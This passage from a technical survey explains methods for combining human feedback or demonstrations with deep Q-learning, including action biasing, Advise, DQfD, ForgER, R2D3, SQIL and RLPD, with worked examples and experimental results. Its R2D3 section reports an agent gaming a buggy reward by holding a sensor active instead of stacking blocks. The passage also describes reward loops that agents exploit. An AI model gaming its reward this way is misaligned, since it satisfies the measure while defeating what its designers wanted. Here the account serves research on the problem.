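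The ranking has two weaknesses. Knox and Stone tried four to six weights for each method that needed one and reported the result for the best, but a designer with one chance to train would not know which weight to choose. They had also tuned the learner's settings for the learner alone, which may have penalised the methods that change its inputs or starting values. The effect of where feedback enters is also hard to separate from the effect of fading it out, because the top three methods all faded the feedback and the bottom four did not. But fading can't explain why action biasing beat the summed reward, because the weights in both methods shrank by 2% per episode.

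### Why high starting values undo the guidance

The learner on its own did best when all its Q-values started at zero, but almost every combination with feedback did better when the Q-values started at about −120.

In Mountain Car, an initial value of zero is optimistic because every action leads to a loss. An action's value can only fall from there, and it falls only when the agent tries the action. Suppose two actions in some state start at zero, the feedback favors the first, and β times the difference in predicted scores is 0.5. The agent takes the recommended action, and with α = 1 its value drops to −1. The totals are now −0.5 for the recommended action and 0 for the other, so the agent stops following the advice after one try. It has to try all the other actions to learn that they lead to equal losses, even though the person gave feedback to spare it those moves.

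Starting the values at −120 reverses the effect. A good driver reaches the top within about 120 steps. If the feedback gets the car there sooner, the values of the recommended actions rise while those of untried actions stay the same, so the agent keeps following the advice. If the feedback is bad and the car takes longer, the recommended actions lose value and the agent abandons them.

A DQN's outputs usually start near zero. This is harmless in a game that only awards points, but optimistic in any task that penalizes time. A designer can subtract a constant from the outputs at the start, or give the feedback enough weight that it still influences the choice of action after the first penalties.

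### A second task and a range of weights

In 2012 Knox and Stone retested the four most successful methods, this time over a wide range of weights. They also added the cart pole task, in which the agent earns a point for every time step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. One of the two researchers trained the feedback model for the new task.

Action biasing and control sharing again did best on both tasks. They beat the unaided learner and the feedback model alone, both in total reward and in performance at the end of training. On cart pole, Q augmentation also beat the unaided learner and the feedback model on both measures, but it did significantly worse than action biasing and control sharing. Adding the predicted score to the reward made no significant difference there, even at the best weight. The methods ranked similarly when Knox and Stone compared their results at the worst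 weight and the range of weights over which each one helped.

They concluded from this that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update. Q augmentation affects both and performed in between the others. Their explanation is that people usually add a bonus to the reward to guide exploration, and the bonus does this only by distorting the values. Biasing the choice of action also guides exploration, but lets the agent learn accurate values from experience.

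Although the summed reward failed on cart pole, a plain bonus for pushing the cart the right way nearly doubled the time the pole stayed up in the similar task that Harutyunyan and colleagues used. Their bonus followed a fixed, correct rule, whereas a feedback model reflects one trainer's habits and errors.

### Fading the influence region by region

A weight that shrinks on a fixed schedule suits a person who trains the agent first and then leaves. If people can step in at any time, their feedback should count where they have recently trained the agent and fade elsewhere. Knox and Stone built a method for this in the same 2012 work, using features that each respond to one region of the state space.

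Every feature i has a trace e_i between 0 and 1, which records how recently the person trained the agent in that region. With f_i for the strength of the feature in the current state, also between 0 and 1, each time step does one of two things:

- During training, e_i rises to min(1, e_i + 0.2 f_i).
- Without training, every trace shrinks by a constant factor.

The weight in the current state is then

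β = c Σ e_i f_i / Σ f_i

where c is the largest weight allowed. Suppose the person has trained the agent for three time steps in a state where only the first feature is active, at full strength. Its trace is 0.6 and all others are zero, so β in that state is 0.6c. In a nearby state where the first feature has strength 0.9 and a second has 0.3, β is 0.54c/1.2 = 0.45c. Far away, where the first feature is silent, β is zero and the agent relies on its Q-values.

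Knox and Stone set c near the upper end of the weights that had worked in their tests with a fixed schedule. For action biasing, c was 100 on Mountain Car and 200 on cart pole. In recently trained Mountain Car states, a difference of 1 between two predicted scores could therefore outweigh a gap of almost 100 between the Q-values.

In the tests, the human trainer began either at once or after 20 to 25 episodes of unaided learning. Agents earned more reward than the unaided learner in every condition, and almost twice as much even in the weakest, control sharing on cart pole with late training. Early training gave the larger total gain, but over runs of equal length, agents with some prior learning did better than beginners in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the other. Each condition had only three runs, all with one of the researchers as the trainer, so the results show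 little more than that the method can work.

Under control sharing, the agent switches abruptly between two policies, and its erratic behaviour makes it harder for a live trainer to give clear feedback.

### DQN-TAMER

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, brought action biasing to a deep Q-network. Their agent trains two separate networks. The first is a DQN that learns Q from environment reward. The second learns Ĥ from people's scores, as in Deep TAMER. The networks meet only when the agent acts:

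a = argmax_a [ α_q Q(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a) ]

With α_h = 0 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and with α_q = 0 it is Deep TAMER. Both weights start at 1. At each time step the agent does the following:

1. It chooses an action by the rule above, apart from occasional random moves.
2. It multiplies α_h by 0.9999.
3. If a new score has arrived, it trains Ĥ on the recent states and actions that the score may refer to.
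4. At regular intervals, it trains Q on a batch of transitions and Ĥ on a batch of earlier scores.

After 10,000 steps α_h is 0.37, and after 30,000 it is 0.05. Feedback can still determine the action after that if the Q-values are close. If the predicted scores of two actions differ by 2 and their Q-values by 0.04, the scores determine the choice until α_h falls below 0.02, which takes about 39,000 steps.

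### What happened when scores came late or stopped

Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN, DQN with the scores added to the reward, Deep TAMER and DQN-TAMER in two small grid worlds. In Maze, the agent looks for a goal in an 8-by-8 grid, with a reward of −0.01 per step and 1 for reaching the goal. In Taxi, the agent picks up a passenger in a 5-by-5 grid and drives them to another square, with a reward of −1 per step and 20 for a correct delivery.

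A simulated trainer gave +1 when a move reduced the agent's distance, in grid squares, to its current target, and −1 otherwise. This rule ignores walls, so it can punish a necessary detour. The trainer didn't respond to every step, and in some tests its scores were subject to delay, with 30% arriving at once, 60% one step later and 10% two steps later. The results are averages over 30 trials, with extreme values trimmed.

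In Maze, adding scores to the reward beat plain DQN when the scores arrived without delay, but this advantage disappeared when they were delayed. DQN-TAMER was the most robust of the four methods when scores were late or rare.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems about whether feedback should be added to the reward or used only to choose actions. The agent trained on the summed reward assigned each raw score to the step at which it arrived, so when feedback was delayed, 70% of the scores went to the wrong step. DQN-TAMER spread each score over the last few steps and used the results to train a model that predicts feedback. In a fairer comparison, the other agent would have added the same model's predictions to its reward.

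In another test, which does not have this problem, the trainer left after 30 episodes, as a real person might. Deep TAMER then stopped improving because it had no other source of information. DQN-TAMER kept improving from environment reward and outperformed the other three agents in both tasks, including a version of Maze in which the agent saw only the eight squares around it.

Arakawa and colleagues also had a small robot car learn a route through a physical maze from a person's facial expressions. A camera and a classifier turned a happy expression into +1 and expressions such as anger, disgust or sadness into −1. The classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the route. The demonstration had no comparison agent, so it doesn't show how much the facial feedback helped. The section on finding and correcting errors covers how an agent can tolerate so many.

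### Policy shaping: counting labels as evidence

Action biasing adds two quantities with no common unit, so the designer has to find a weight that makes them comparable. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by turning both into probabilities. Its method, Advise, uses "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. In Bahrpeyma's view, the main theoretical advance in the field was to treat this kind of feedback as information about the policy rather than as a reward to collect.

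Advise needs one number from the designer, the probability C that a label is correct. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received in a state, minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely as not to be right beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(right) = C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and two give 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. One "right" and one "wrong" label give 0.5, the same as no labels. With C = 0.5, the labels are noise, and the formula returns 0.5 however many there are.

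When only one action per state can be best, praise for one action also counts against the others. The feedback probability π_F(s,a) is then proportional to C^Δ(s,a) · (1 − C)^(Σ_{b≠a} Δ(s,b)). The agent multiplies π_F(s,a) by π_R(s,a), the action's probability based on the agent's own experience, and rescales the products to add up to 1.

If the agent in cell 2 gives left a 0.7 probability of being the better action, and a person with C = 0.8 has twice labelled a step right as correct, the feedback gives probabilities of 0.94 for right and 0.06 for left. Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for right and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for left, so after normalizing, the agent steps right with probability 0.87. If experience later raises the agent's estimate for left to 0.99, the same labels give right a probability of only 0.14. Strong experience can therefore outweigh the feedback without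 a schedule for fading it.

### How Advise compares with action biasing

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, averaging results over 500 runs of 300 games each. They used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value and so can estimate how likely each action is to be the best. A simulated trainer supplied the labels. The table shows the extra reward compared with the same learner without feedback, as a fraction of the maximum possible.

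| Method | Pac-Man, every action labelled correctly | Frogger, every action labelled correctly | Pac-Man, half labelled, 80% correct | Frogger, half labelled, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Feedback added to reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

*Reinforcement learning with human advice*, a 2020 survey that also counts action biasing and control sharing as policy shaping, reports that Advise outperformed all three rivals. This holds for perfect labels, but with imperfect labels in Pac-Man, action biasing and the summed reward both did better than Advise.

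The table also weakens the ranking from Mountain Car and cart pole. Control sharing, which had been level with action biasing, came last everywhere, and the summed reward was close behind action biasing. However, the summed reward's scores overstate how well it worked. In Frogger, a human reward above 1 sent the agent into endless loops, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep it at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent also moved back and forth between neighbouring squares, and stopped only because the ghost chased it away.

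When only 55% of the labels were correct, all three competing methods did worse than the unaided learner in Pac-Man, while Advise roughly matched it. But Advise was given the true value of C. With real people, a designer has to estimate C, and an estimate that is too low wastes feedback. When the true C was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit. An estimate that was too high sped up learning in these two games, but it can lead to a bad policy when labels are rare.

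Advise kept its advantage in a larger Frogger with about 33,000 states, where the other methods had almost no effect. Those methods used weights tuned for the small game, and the weights faded long before the agent had learned the large one. Advise uses the parameter C, which describes the person giving feedback and doesn't depend on the size of the task.

### Policy shaping with real people

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, had 26 people judge each action in recorded Pac-Man games. They set C to 0.7 for everyone and let a Q-learning agent play 1,000 games with each person's labels. On one board, agents averaged 426 points without feedback, 444 with a simulated trainer's labels and 462 with people's labels. On another, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

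People did better than the simulated trainer because they accepted more than one way of winning. The simulated trainer compared each move with a single winning policy and marked every departure as wrong, including good moves. Tests with such trainers may therefore understate what people can contribute. However, the people gave all their labels before learning began, and the game paused after every move, so they never had to keep up with a live agent.

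They also stayed silent about 30% of the time. Telling people that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval made their labels less useful, and their agents averaged 447 and 371.

### Policy shaping in a deep Q-network

The formula for Advise counts labels for each state, but an agent that sees continuous measurements or images hardly ever meets the same state twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, therefore trained a network to predict the probability y that an action is right. If a person calls the action right, the loss is

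−log[ Cy + (1 − C)(1 − y) ]

With C = 1, this is the usual loss, −log y. With C = 0.8, the loss is only −log 0.2 = 1.61 even when the network predicts y = 0, so a single wrong label can't push the network to an extreme.

Wei and colleagues combined the result with a double DQN and tested it on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only when its tip was very near a target. A simulated trainer labelled every tenth action for the first 10,000 steps. They compared this agent with DQN-TAMER and a plain DQN, both with the best of ten settings and averaged over 100 randomly chosen settings. They included the average because repeating hours of human training to find good settings is impractical. The table gives total reward relative to the plain DQN.

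| Correct labels | Policy shaping, average setting | DQN-TAMER, average setting | Policy shaping, best setting | DQN-TAMER, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% | +35% | +25% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% | +15% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% | +6% | +11% |

At 60% correct labels, DQN-TAMER was significantly worse than a plain DQN on average, though significantly better with its best setting. Bad feedback can evidently still do harm within a limited training time, even when it only guides the choice of action. The fading schedule probably explains much of the poor performance. In this test α_q was 1 − α_h, so the agent began by following the feedback alone. α_h then took between 33,000 and 333,000 steps to fall to 0.37, compared with 10,000 in the original.

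The deep version of policy shaping loses some of Advise's advantages. The network can overfit wrong labels, so Wei and colleagues gradually pulled its predictions towards 0.5, which means the designer must again choose a fading schedule. A DQN also has no measure of its own uncertainty. Wei and colleagues derived π_R from the Q-values with Boltzmann exploration, where an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/T) and the temperature T falls over time. Those probabilities depend on the size of the Q-values and the choice of T, so a badly trained network can produce probabilities as extreme as those of a well-trained one.

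### Do the early findings hold for deep networks?

Newer work shows that guiding the choice of action can help a deep Q-learner. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), a trainer gives a direction for improvement, such as "more to the left", and a network learns to predict these corrections. In every second episode, the program corrects the actions of a double DQN before carrying them out. The double DQN still learns its Q-values only from the task's reward.

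In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 labels reduced the training needed by about a third. In a navigation task, a four-legged robot received no reward until it reached its goal or hit something. The agent learned almost nothing without labels, but 350 to 500 were enough to guide it. Good-or-bad scores used in the same way required five times as many labels in billiards and nearly ten times as many in navigation. Programs supplied the labels in these comparisons, though Schiavi and colleagues also trained a navigation policy with real human feedback and ran it on a robot.

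*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) applies the same separation to people's comparisons, using them only to direct exploration towards promising states. The agent uses what it finds there to learn how to reach different goals. Wrong answers slow exploration, but the agent still converges to the best policy.

Neither method was tested against a summed reward, so these results don't show which approach is better. Of the experiments here, only those of Arakawa and colleagues compared the two approaches with a DQN, and their handling of delay also differed between the two. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units and learned from a few grid coordinates or squares, which is much simpler than learning a game from its screen.

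There are two reasons to expect the ranking to carry over to a DQN. A DQN is off-policy, so guidance distorts its values less than it distorts SARSA's, and the loops that a summed reward can create depend on the rewards, whatever kind of model stores the values. But deep networks worsen a problem that the linear learner also had. If the feedback steers the agent away from an action for 20,000 steps, the network gets few examples of that action and estimates its value largely from other cases. When the weight on the feedback fades, the agent will try the action if the estimate is too high, and its play may get worse until the estimate comes down. Schiavi and colleagues left every second episode unguided, which gives the network examples of the agent's own choices from the start.

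Summed rewards have worked well in deep learning, in FRESH and *GUIDE*. In *GUIDE*, people rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse, and the program added each rating to the environment reward. This raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with the same kind of learner without feedback. Two of the three games subtracted a point per step and ended after 15 seconds, so an agent could gain little from loops. The actions were also continuous, such as a destination anywhere on a map, and the learner was an actor-critic, which trains a separate network to produce actions. Such an agent can't list every action and pick the one with the highest Q + βĤ, but it can use a summed reward without any change to the algorithm.

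## Putting demonstrations into the Q-network's loss

Feedback that only guides the choice of action leaves the agent to learn the value of each action on its own, while a demonstration gives it transitions to learn from directly. Because Q-learning is off-policy, a designer can add these transitions to the replay buffer without changing the algorithm. In early tests of this approach, an agent called Human Experience Replay, which mixed demonstrations into its training batches, played only slightly better than random, according to Hester and colleagues. They traced much of the problem to the actions that the demonstrator didn't take.

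### Why filling the buffer was not enough

A demonstration of the corridor contains four steps right and no step left. The network still outputs a value for stepping left, but it has no data on what that step leads to. That value depends on the initial weights and on how the network generalises from other cases. Hester and colleagues call such values ungrounded.

The TD target uses them anyway, because its max covers every action. Suppose an agent trains only on the demonstration, and its network assigns a value of 1.5 to stepping left from cell 3. The target for stepping right from cell 2 is then 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, when it should be 0.9. The error spreads back to earlier cells, so stepping right gets 1.22 instead of 0.81 in cell 1, and 1.09 instead of 0.729 in cell 0. An agent with these values would walk to cell 3 and then step left, although every move in its data was a step right.

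An agent that can act will correct the mistake. It steps left from cell 3, lands in cell 2, and lowers the value from 1.5 to 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.22. After a second step left, the value is 0.98, which is below the 1 for finishing, so the agent goes to the goal. But an Atari game can have 18 actions and far more screens than any agent will visit, so these corrections take a long time, and they never happen during training on demonstrations alone. A deep network can worsen the problem, because raising the value of a demonstrated action may also raise the values of other actions, which are used to compute the next targets.

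### The large-margin loss

Hester and colleagues added a loss that pushes the demonstrated action above all the others:

J_E = max_a [ Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a) ] − Q(s,a_E)

Here a_E is the action the demonstrator took. The margin l(a_E,a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other action.

Suppose the demonstrated action has a value of 1.0 and the only other action has a value of 0.5. Adding the margin of 0.8 raises the other action to 1.3 in the loss. The loss is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3, even though the network already ranks the two actions correctly. Training raises the first value and lowers the second until they are 0.8 apart, for example at 1.15 and 0.35. The max then selects the demonstrated action, and the loss is zero.

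In cell 3 of the corridor, the TD loss holds the value of stepping right at 1, so the margin loss pushes the value of stepping left down to 0.2. That estimate is also wrong, since the true value is 0.81. But an estimate that is too low doesn't affect the targets as long as another action in the same state has a higher estimate.

The margin loss can't replace the TD loss, because it only compares actions within the same state. Values of 100 and 99 in cell 3 and of 5 and 4 in cell 2 satisfy it but make no sense as predictions of reward. An agent that started with such values would have to relearn them as soon as it began to act.

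### DQfD step by step

The full algorithm, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), minimises a sum of four losses:

J = J_DQ + λ₁J_n + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

- J_DQ is the one-step loss of double Q-learning.
- J_n is the same loss with ten steps of reward in the target.
- J_E is the margin loss.
- J_L2 penalises large weights, to keep the network from overfitting a small set of demonstrations.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, and λ₃ is 0.00001. Training has two phases:

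1. The network trains on 750,000 batches of demonstrations before the agent takes a single step.
2. The agent plays, making a random move 1% of the time, and adds its transitions to the buffer. Once the buffer is full, new transitions replace the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. The network trains on a mixture of the two. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations.

Prioritised replay determines how much of each batch comes from the person. A transition's priority is the size of its TD error plus a constant, which is 1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own transitions. The program draws transitions in proportion to their priority raised to the power 0.4. If a demonstration and one of the agent's transitions both have an error of 0.1, the program draws the demonstration 2.6 times as often. If both errors are 5, the ratio is only 1.08. The larger constant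 therefore matters most for demonstrations that the network already predicts well, which the program would otherwise rarely draw again.

In the hardest games, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, the program drew demonstrations more often as training went on. Hester and colleagues think this is because the demonstrations became more useful as the agent reached new screens. In most other games, the rate levelled off.

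### Results on 42 Atari games

One person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, giving 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with pure imitation and with a strong DQN that used double Q-learning, prioritised replay and ten-step targets but no demonstrations. They ran each method four times per game.

DQfD did better than the DQN over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the DQN took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat pure imitation in 39 games. It beat the person's best attempt in 14 games and the worst attempt in 29.

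The lead did not always last. The table shows each method's average score over its best three million steps, for six games that illustrate the range of results.

| Game | Best demonstration | DQfD | DQN without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 |
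| Gopher | 22,520 | 7,810 | 12,003 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 |

By this measure, the DQN without demonstrations scored higher in 22 of the 42 games, though often by very little. Demonstrations made the most lasting difference in games where random exploration finds almost no reward. Even in those games, DQfD could still score far below the human player, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge.

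### Which losses mattered

Hester and colleagues removed two of the losses, one at a time, in Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly, as expected from the argument about ungrounded values. Removing the ten-step loss hurt early performance almost as much.

They also compared DQfD with three simpler methods in the same two games. Replay Buffer Spiking fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start but lets the agent's transitions replace them. Human Experience Replay keeps the demonstrations and mixes them into every batch. Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories replaces the margin loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a category. To make the comparison fair, all three also used prioritised replay and multi-step targets. DQfD beat all of them in both games, but the cross-entropy method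 did much better than the two without an imitation loss. Having an imitation loss therefore seems to have mattered more than its exact form.

This evidence comes from only two games, both among the 11 in which DQfD beat all earlier published results. Hester and colleagues did not test the weight penalty, the pretraining or the priority bonus separately.

### When the demonstrator was wrong

The margin loss does not depend on reward. It favours the demonstrator's action even when that action is bad, and even after the agent has found a better one.

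Suppose a recording shows the person stepping left from cell 2 and ends there. The agent later tries both actions and gets the correct TD targets, 0.729 for left and 0.9 for right. If the margin loss has the same weight as each squared TD error, the total loss is smallest when the value of left is 1.21 and the value of right is 0.41, so the agent steps left. The error also spreads to cell 1, where the target for stepping right is now 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09 instead of 0.81.

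Lowering the weight of the margin loss reduces the damage. With a weight of 0.1, the values settle at 0.78 for left and 0.85 for right, so the agent makes the better choice. In this example, the agent copies the demonstrator's mistake whenever the weight exceeds 0.171, the true difference in value between the two actions. Overcoming a smaller mistake therefore requires a lower weight.

More experience helps too, since the agent's own transitions add to the TD loss but not to the margin loss. But DQfD never discards the demonstrations, so the bias never quite disappears. This bias may explain some of the 22 games in which the agent without demonstrations did better in the end. The scores can't confirm this, because the two agents also differed in pretraining, weight penalty and batch contents.

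### Reducing the weight or switching the loss off

Ibarz and colleagues found that fading out the margin loss helps in some games and hurts in others. The right weight for the loss also depends on the task. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018) tuned it on four small control tasks and settled on 1 for three of them and 0.00001 for the other.

A program can also decide state by state whether to apply the margin loss. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes its demonstrations from a simple rule-based driver, which is safe but not very good. A filter applies the loss only where the driver's action looks at least as good as the agent's current estimate. In the example above, an agent that already valued stepping right more highly would ignore the recorded step left. This filter can fail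 because it depends on the agent's Q-values. Early in training, an ungrounded value that is too high could switch off the loss that was supposed to lower it.

The same method also reduces the share of demonstrations in each batch, from 60% to zero over the first 1,000 episodes.

### Forgetting the demonstrations

Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, built their method, ForgER, around this gradual removal. The agent first trains only on demonstrations, with the same four losses as DQfD. Once it starts to act, the share of demonstrations in each batch falls steadily from 100% to zero, and the margin loss disappears with them.

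They tested several schedules in Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. The demonstrations had three levels of quality, and each result is an average of ten runs.

- **Good demonstrations.** The agent improved markedly only after it had stopped using them. Its score dropped for a moment and then rose well above the demonstrator's. Dropping the demonstrations immediately after pretraining brought no benefit.
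- **Middling demonstrations.** DQfD learned more from these than from the good ones, probably because they covered a wider range of situations. Gradual forgetting still did better.
- **Bad demonstrations, which ended in crashes.** The sooner the agent forgot them, the higher it scored.

Forgetting also helps when the recorded actions don't match the ones available to the agent. In Minecraft, people can turn the camera by any angle, while a Q-network needs a short list of possible turns. Skrynnik and colleagues converted people's recordings of a wood-chopping task into 7 actions, and also made a more accurate conversion into 10. Forgetting beat a constant 10% share of demonstrations with 7 actions, but the difference was insignificant with 10. In the same task, ForgER collected 62 pieces of wood out of a possible 64, compared with 49 for DQfD. Maps of what influenced each network's output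 suggested that DQfD had overfitted, since it responded to blocks unrelated to trees.

The designer still has to choose how fast the agent forgets the demonstrations, and the right speed depends on their quality. POfD, an algorithm designed for imperfect demonstrators, learned more than ForgER from low-scoring recordings, but ForgER did better when the flaws came from converting the actions.

### Asking for demonstrations only where they are needed

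Full recordings waste some of the person's effort on situations the agent can already handle. In Active DQN, Chen and colleagues instead have the agent request help during training. When the agent's uncertainty in the current state is high compared with recent steps, the demonstrator takes over for five steps. The agent then learns from those steps with a TD loss and a margin loss.

Chen and colleagues measured uncertainty in two ways. One method gave the Q-network ten heads and used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much their estimates disagreed. Suppose two heads value a pair of actions at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one state, and at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5) in another. The heads prefer different actions in both states, but the choice hardly matters in the second. The divergence is about 0.11 for the first state and 0.001 for the second, so the agent asks about the first. The other method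 added learned random noise to the weights of the last layer and used the resulting variance of the best action's value.

The table gives the median number of steps to solve each task over 20 runs. The first figure in each cell is for the ten-head network, and the second is for the noisy network.

| Task | No demonstrations | DQfD | Asking at random | Asking when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
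| Cart-Pole | 8,000 / 13,000 | 7,500 / 8,000 | 7,500 / 10,000 | 7,000 / 9,500 |
| Acrobot | 57,000 / 114,000 | 38,000 / 95,000 | 31,000 / 55,000 | 25,000 / 8,000 |
| Mountain Car | 210,000 / 190,000 | 140,000 / 300,000 | 100,000 / 170,000 | 85,000 / 230,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 260,000 / 355,000 | 500,000 / 402,500 | 217,500 / 160,000 | 205,000 / 47,500 |

Requesting demonstrations when the agent was uncertain beat DQfD in seven of the eight comparisons. Much of the gain seems to come from spreading the demonstrations over training, because requesting them at random times also beat DQfD in six. With ten heads, requests based on uncertainty did only a little better than random ones. With the noisy network, they did much better in Acrobot and Lunar Lander but worse in Mountain Car.

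Imperfect demonstrations can also slow learning. On Lunar Lander, DQfD took longer than an agent with no demonstrations. Chen and colleagues used partly trained DQNs as demonstrators because these could not fully solve the tasks. Active DQN performed well with these weak but consistent demonstrators, but both it and DQfD did worse when an otherwise perfect demonstrator made random moves 40% of the time.

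The demonstrations came from a program, so the experiments didn't test whether a person would tolerate thousands of interruptions. In Lunar Lander, the agent could request 3,000 demonstrated steps, or 600 interruptions. A person can also decide when to take over, which the next section covers.

### Ape-X DQfD: much more experience, less imitation

Later agents kept the demonstrations but relied less on imitating them. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) combined DQfD with a system in which 128 copies of the agent play at once. Their agent, Ape-X DQfD, has no pretraining phase. A quarter of every training batch comes from the demonstrations, and the margin loss applies only to the demonstrator's best episode.

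With a larger network, the agent beat an average human player in 40 of the 42 games and the best demonstration in 34. It was the first deep reinforcement learner to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The new treatment of demonstrations doesn't fully explain these results, because the agent also looked ten times as far ahead (γ = 0.999 instead of 0.99). Without an extra loss to keep learning stable over this longer horizon, performance eventually collapsed.

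In tests on six games, removing the margin loss made no significant difference. Pohlen and colleagues suspect this is because they had applied it to only one episode. Removing the demonstrations severely reduced scores in the games with rare rewards. In Seaquest, where random moves provide enough exploration, demonstrations did not help and may have hurt performance.

### R2D3: a very small share of demonstrations

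Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) dropped the margin loss in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*. Their agent, R2D3, applies the same five-step double Q-learning loss to demonstrations and to its own experience. Its network is recurrent, so it carries memory from one step to the next.

They built eight tasks in a three-dimensional world whose layout changes in every episode. In one, the agent has to find a bat, knock a ball off a stand and use the ball to open a door. The agent normally receives a reward only at the end, after hundreds of actions. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations per task.

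R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and did better than the average demonstrator on four. The same agent without demonstrations never earned a positive reward, even after billions of steps. Pure imitation also failed, as did an agent that Gulcehre and colleagues labelled DQfD. Because that agent was R2D3 with a network without memory, its failure is weak evidence about the margin loss.

The share of demonstrations in each batch had a strong effect. In four tasks the best share was 1 in 256, the smallest that Gulcehre and colleagues tried. A batch holds 32 sequences, so the network trained on a demonstration about once every eight batches. Gulcehre and colleagues think a larger share may cause the network to overfit the demonstrations. Even the smallest share changed how the agent explored. In the bat-and-ball task, agents with demonstrations soon learned to pick up and raise the bat, before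 they had earned any reward, while agents without them rarely touched it.

R2D3 has no imitation loss, so the agent can depart from the demonstrators' methods. This lets it improve on the demonstrators, but also lets it exploit mistakes in the environment reward. One task required stacking two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor. The agent instead found that pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way kept the sensor active after the block was gone. Once Gulcehre and colleagues fixed this bug, the agent learned to stack the blocks.

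### SQIL: a fixed reward for demonstrations

All the methods so far need an environment reward. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) showed that Q-learning can also imitate demonstrations without one. It gives demonstrated transitions a reward of 1 and the agent's own transitions a reward of 0, and each batch contains equal numbers of both. The TD target carries the reward back to other states, so the agent learns to return to demonstrated states after straying from them.

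Plain imitation lacks this ability. When Reddy and colleagues started a racing car at right angles to the track, a position absent from the demonstrations, plain imitation usually drove straight onto the grass and scored −45. SQIL turned the car back onto the road and scored 375, compared with 480 for the expert. From the usual starting position, the two methods did almost equally well. In Lunar Lander with an unfamiliar start, SQIL succeeded 89% of the time. Setting γ to zero, which stops value from propagating back to earlier states, reduced this to 41%.

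The average reward for good behaviour shrinks as the agent improves, because its own copies of the demonstrated moves get a reward of 0. Sampling equally from the demonstrations and the agent's own experience keeps this average from falling below one half when the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator.

A constant positive reward can also cause the same loops as praise. Suppose the agent's own half of the batch holds only moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3. The step right from cell 2 then appears with a reward of 1 in an eighth of the batch and with a reward of 0 in a quarter, so its average reward is 1/3. At γ = 0.9, moving back and forth is worth 4.74/3 = 1.58, which is more than the value of 1 for finishing. Reddy and colleagues did not see this problem, even in Lunar Lander, where success ends the episode. They recommend stopping training once the loss has settled.

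SQIL does not use the environment reward, so it cannot detect when its behavior is better than the demonstrations. It is suited to tasks that have no reward function rather than to speeding up ordinary reinforcement learning.

### RLPD: limiting the values of unseen actions

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, returned to the simplest idea, which is to mix earlier data into the batches without pretraining or an imitation loss. A naive version of this had the familiar problem of ungrounded values, and in some tasks the Q-values grew without limit. Their method, RLPD, prevents this by changing the network.

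The change is layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer so that their overall size stays fixed. The Q-value is the product of these outputs, ψ, and a final set of weights, w. If ψ can't have a length above 1, then

|Q(s,a)| = |w · relu(ψ)| ≤ ‖w‖

where relu sets negative numbers to zero. The bound holds for every action, including those that nobody has tried. If w has a length of 2, no unseen action can have a value of 50. The value may still be wrong, but the agent can try the action and correct it. Unlike the margin loss, normalisation doesn't favour the demonstrator's choice.

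RLPD also draws half of each batch from the earlier data, trains ten Q-networks at once and can update them many times per step. On 21 simulated robot tasks it matched or beat the best earlier methods, reaching up to 2.5 times the previous best result. In the clearest test, which used just 22 human demonstrations of tasks for a robot hand, RLPD beat earlier work that had used far more data. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of these tasks.

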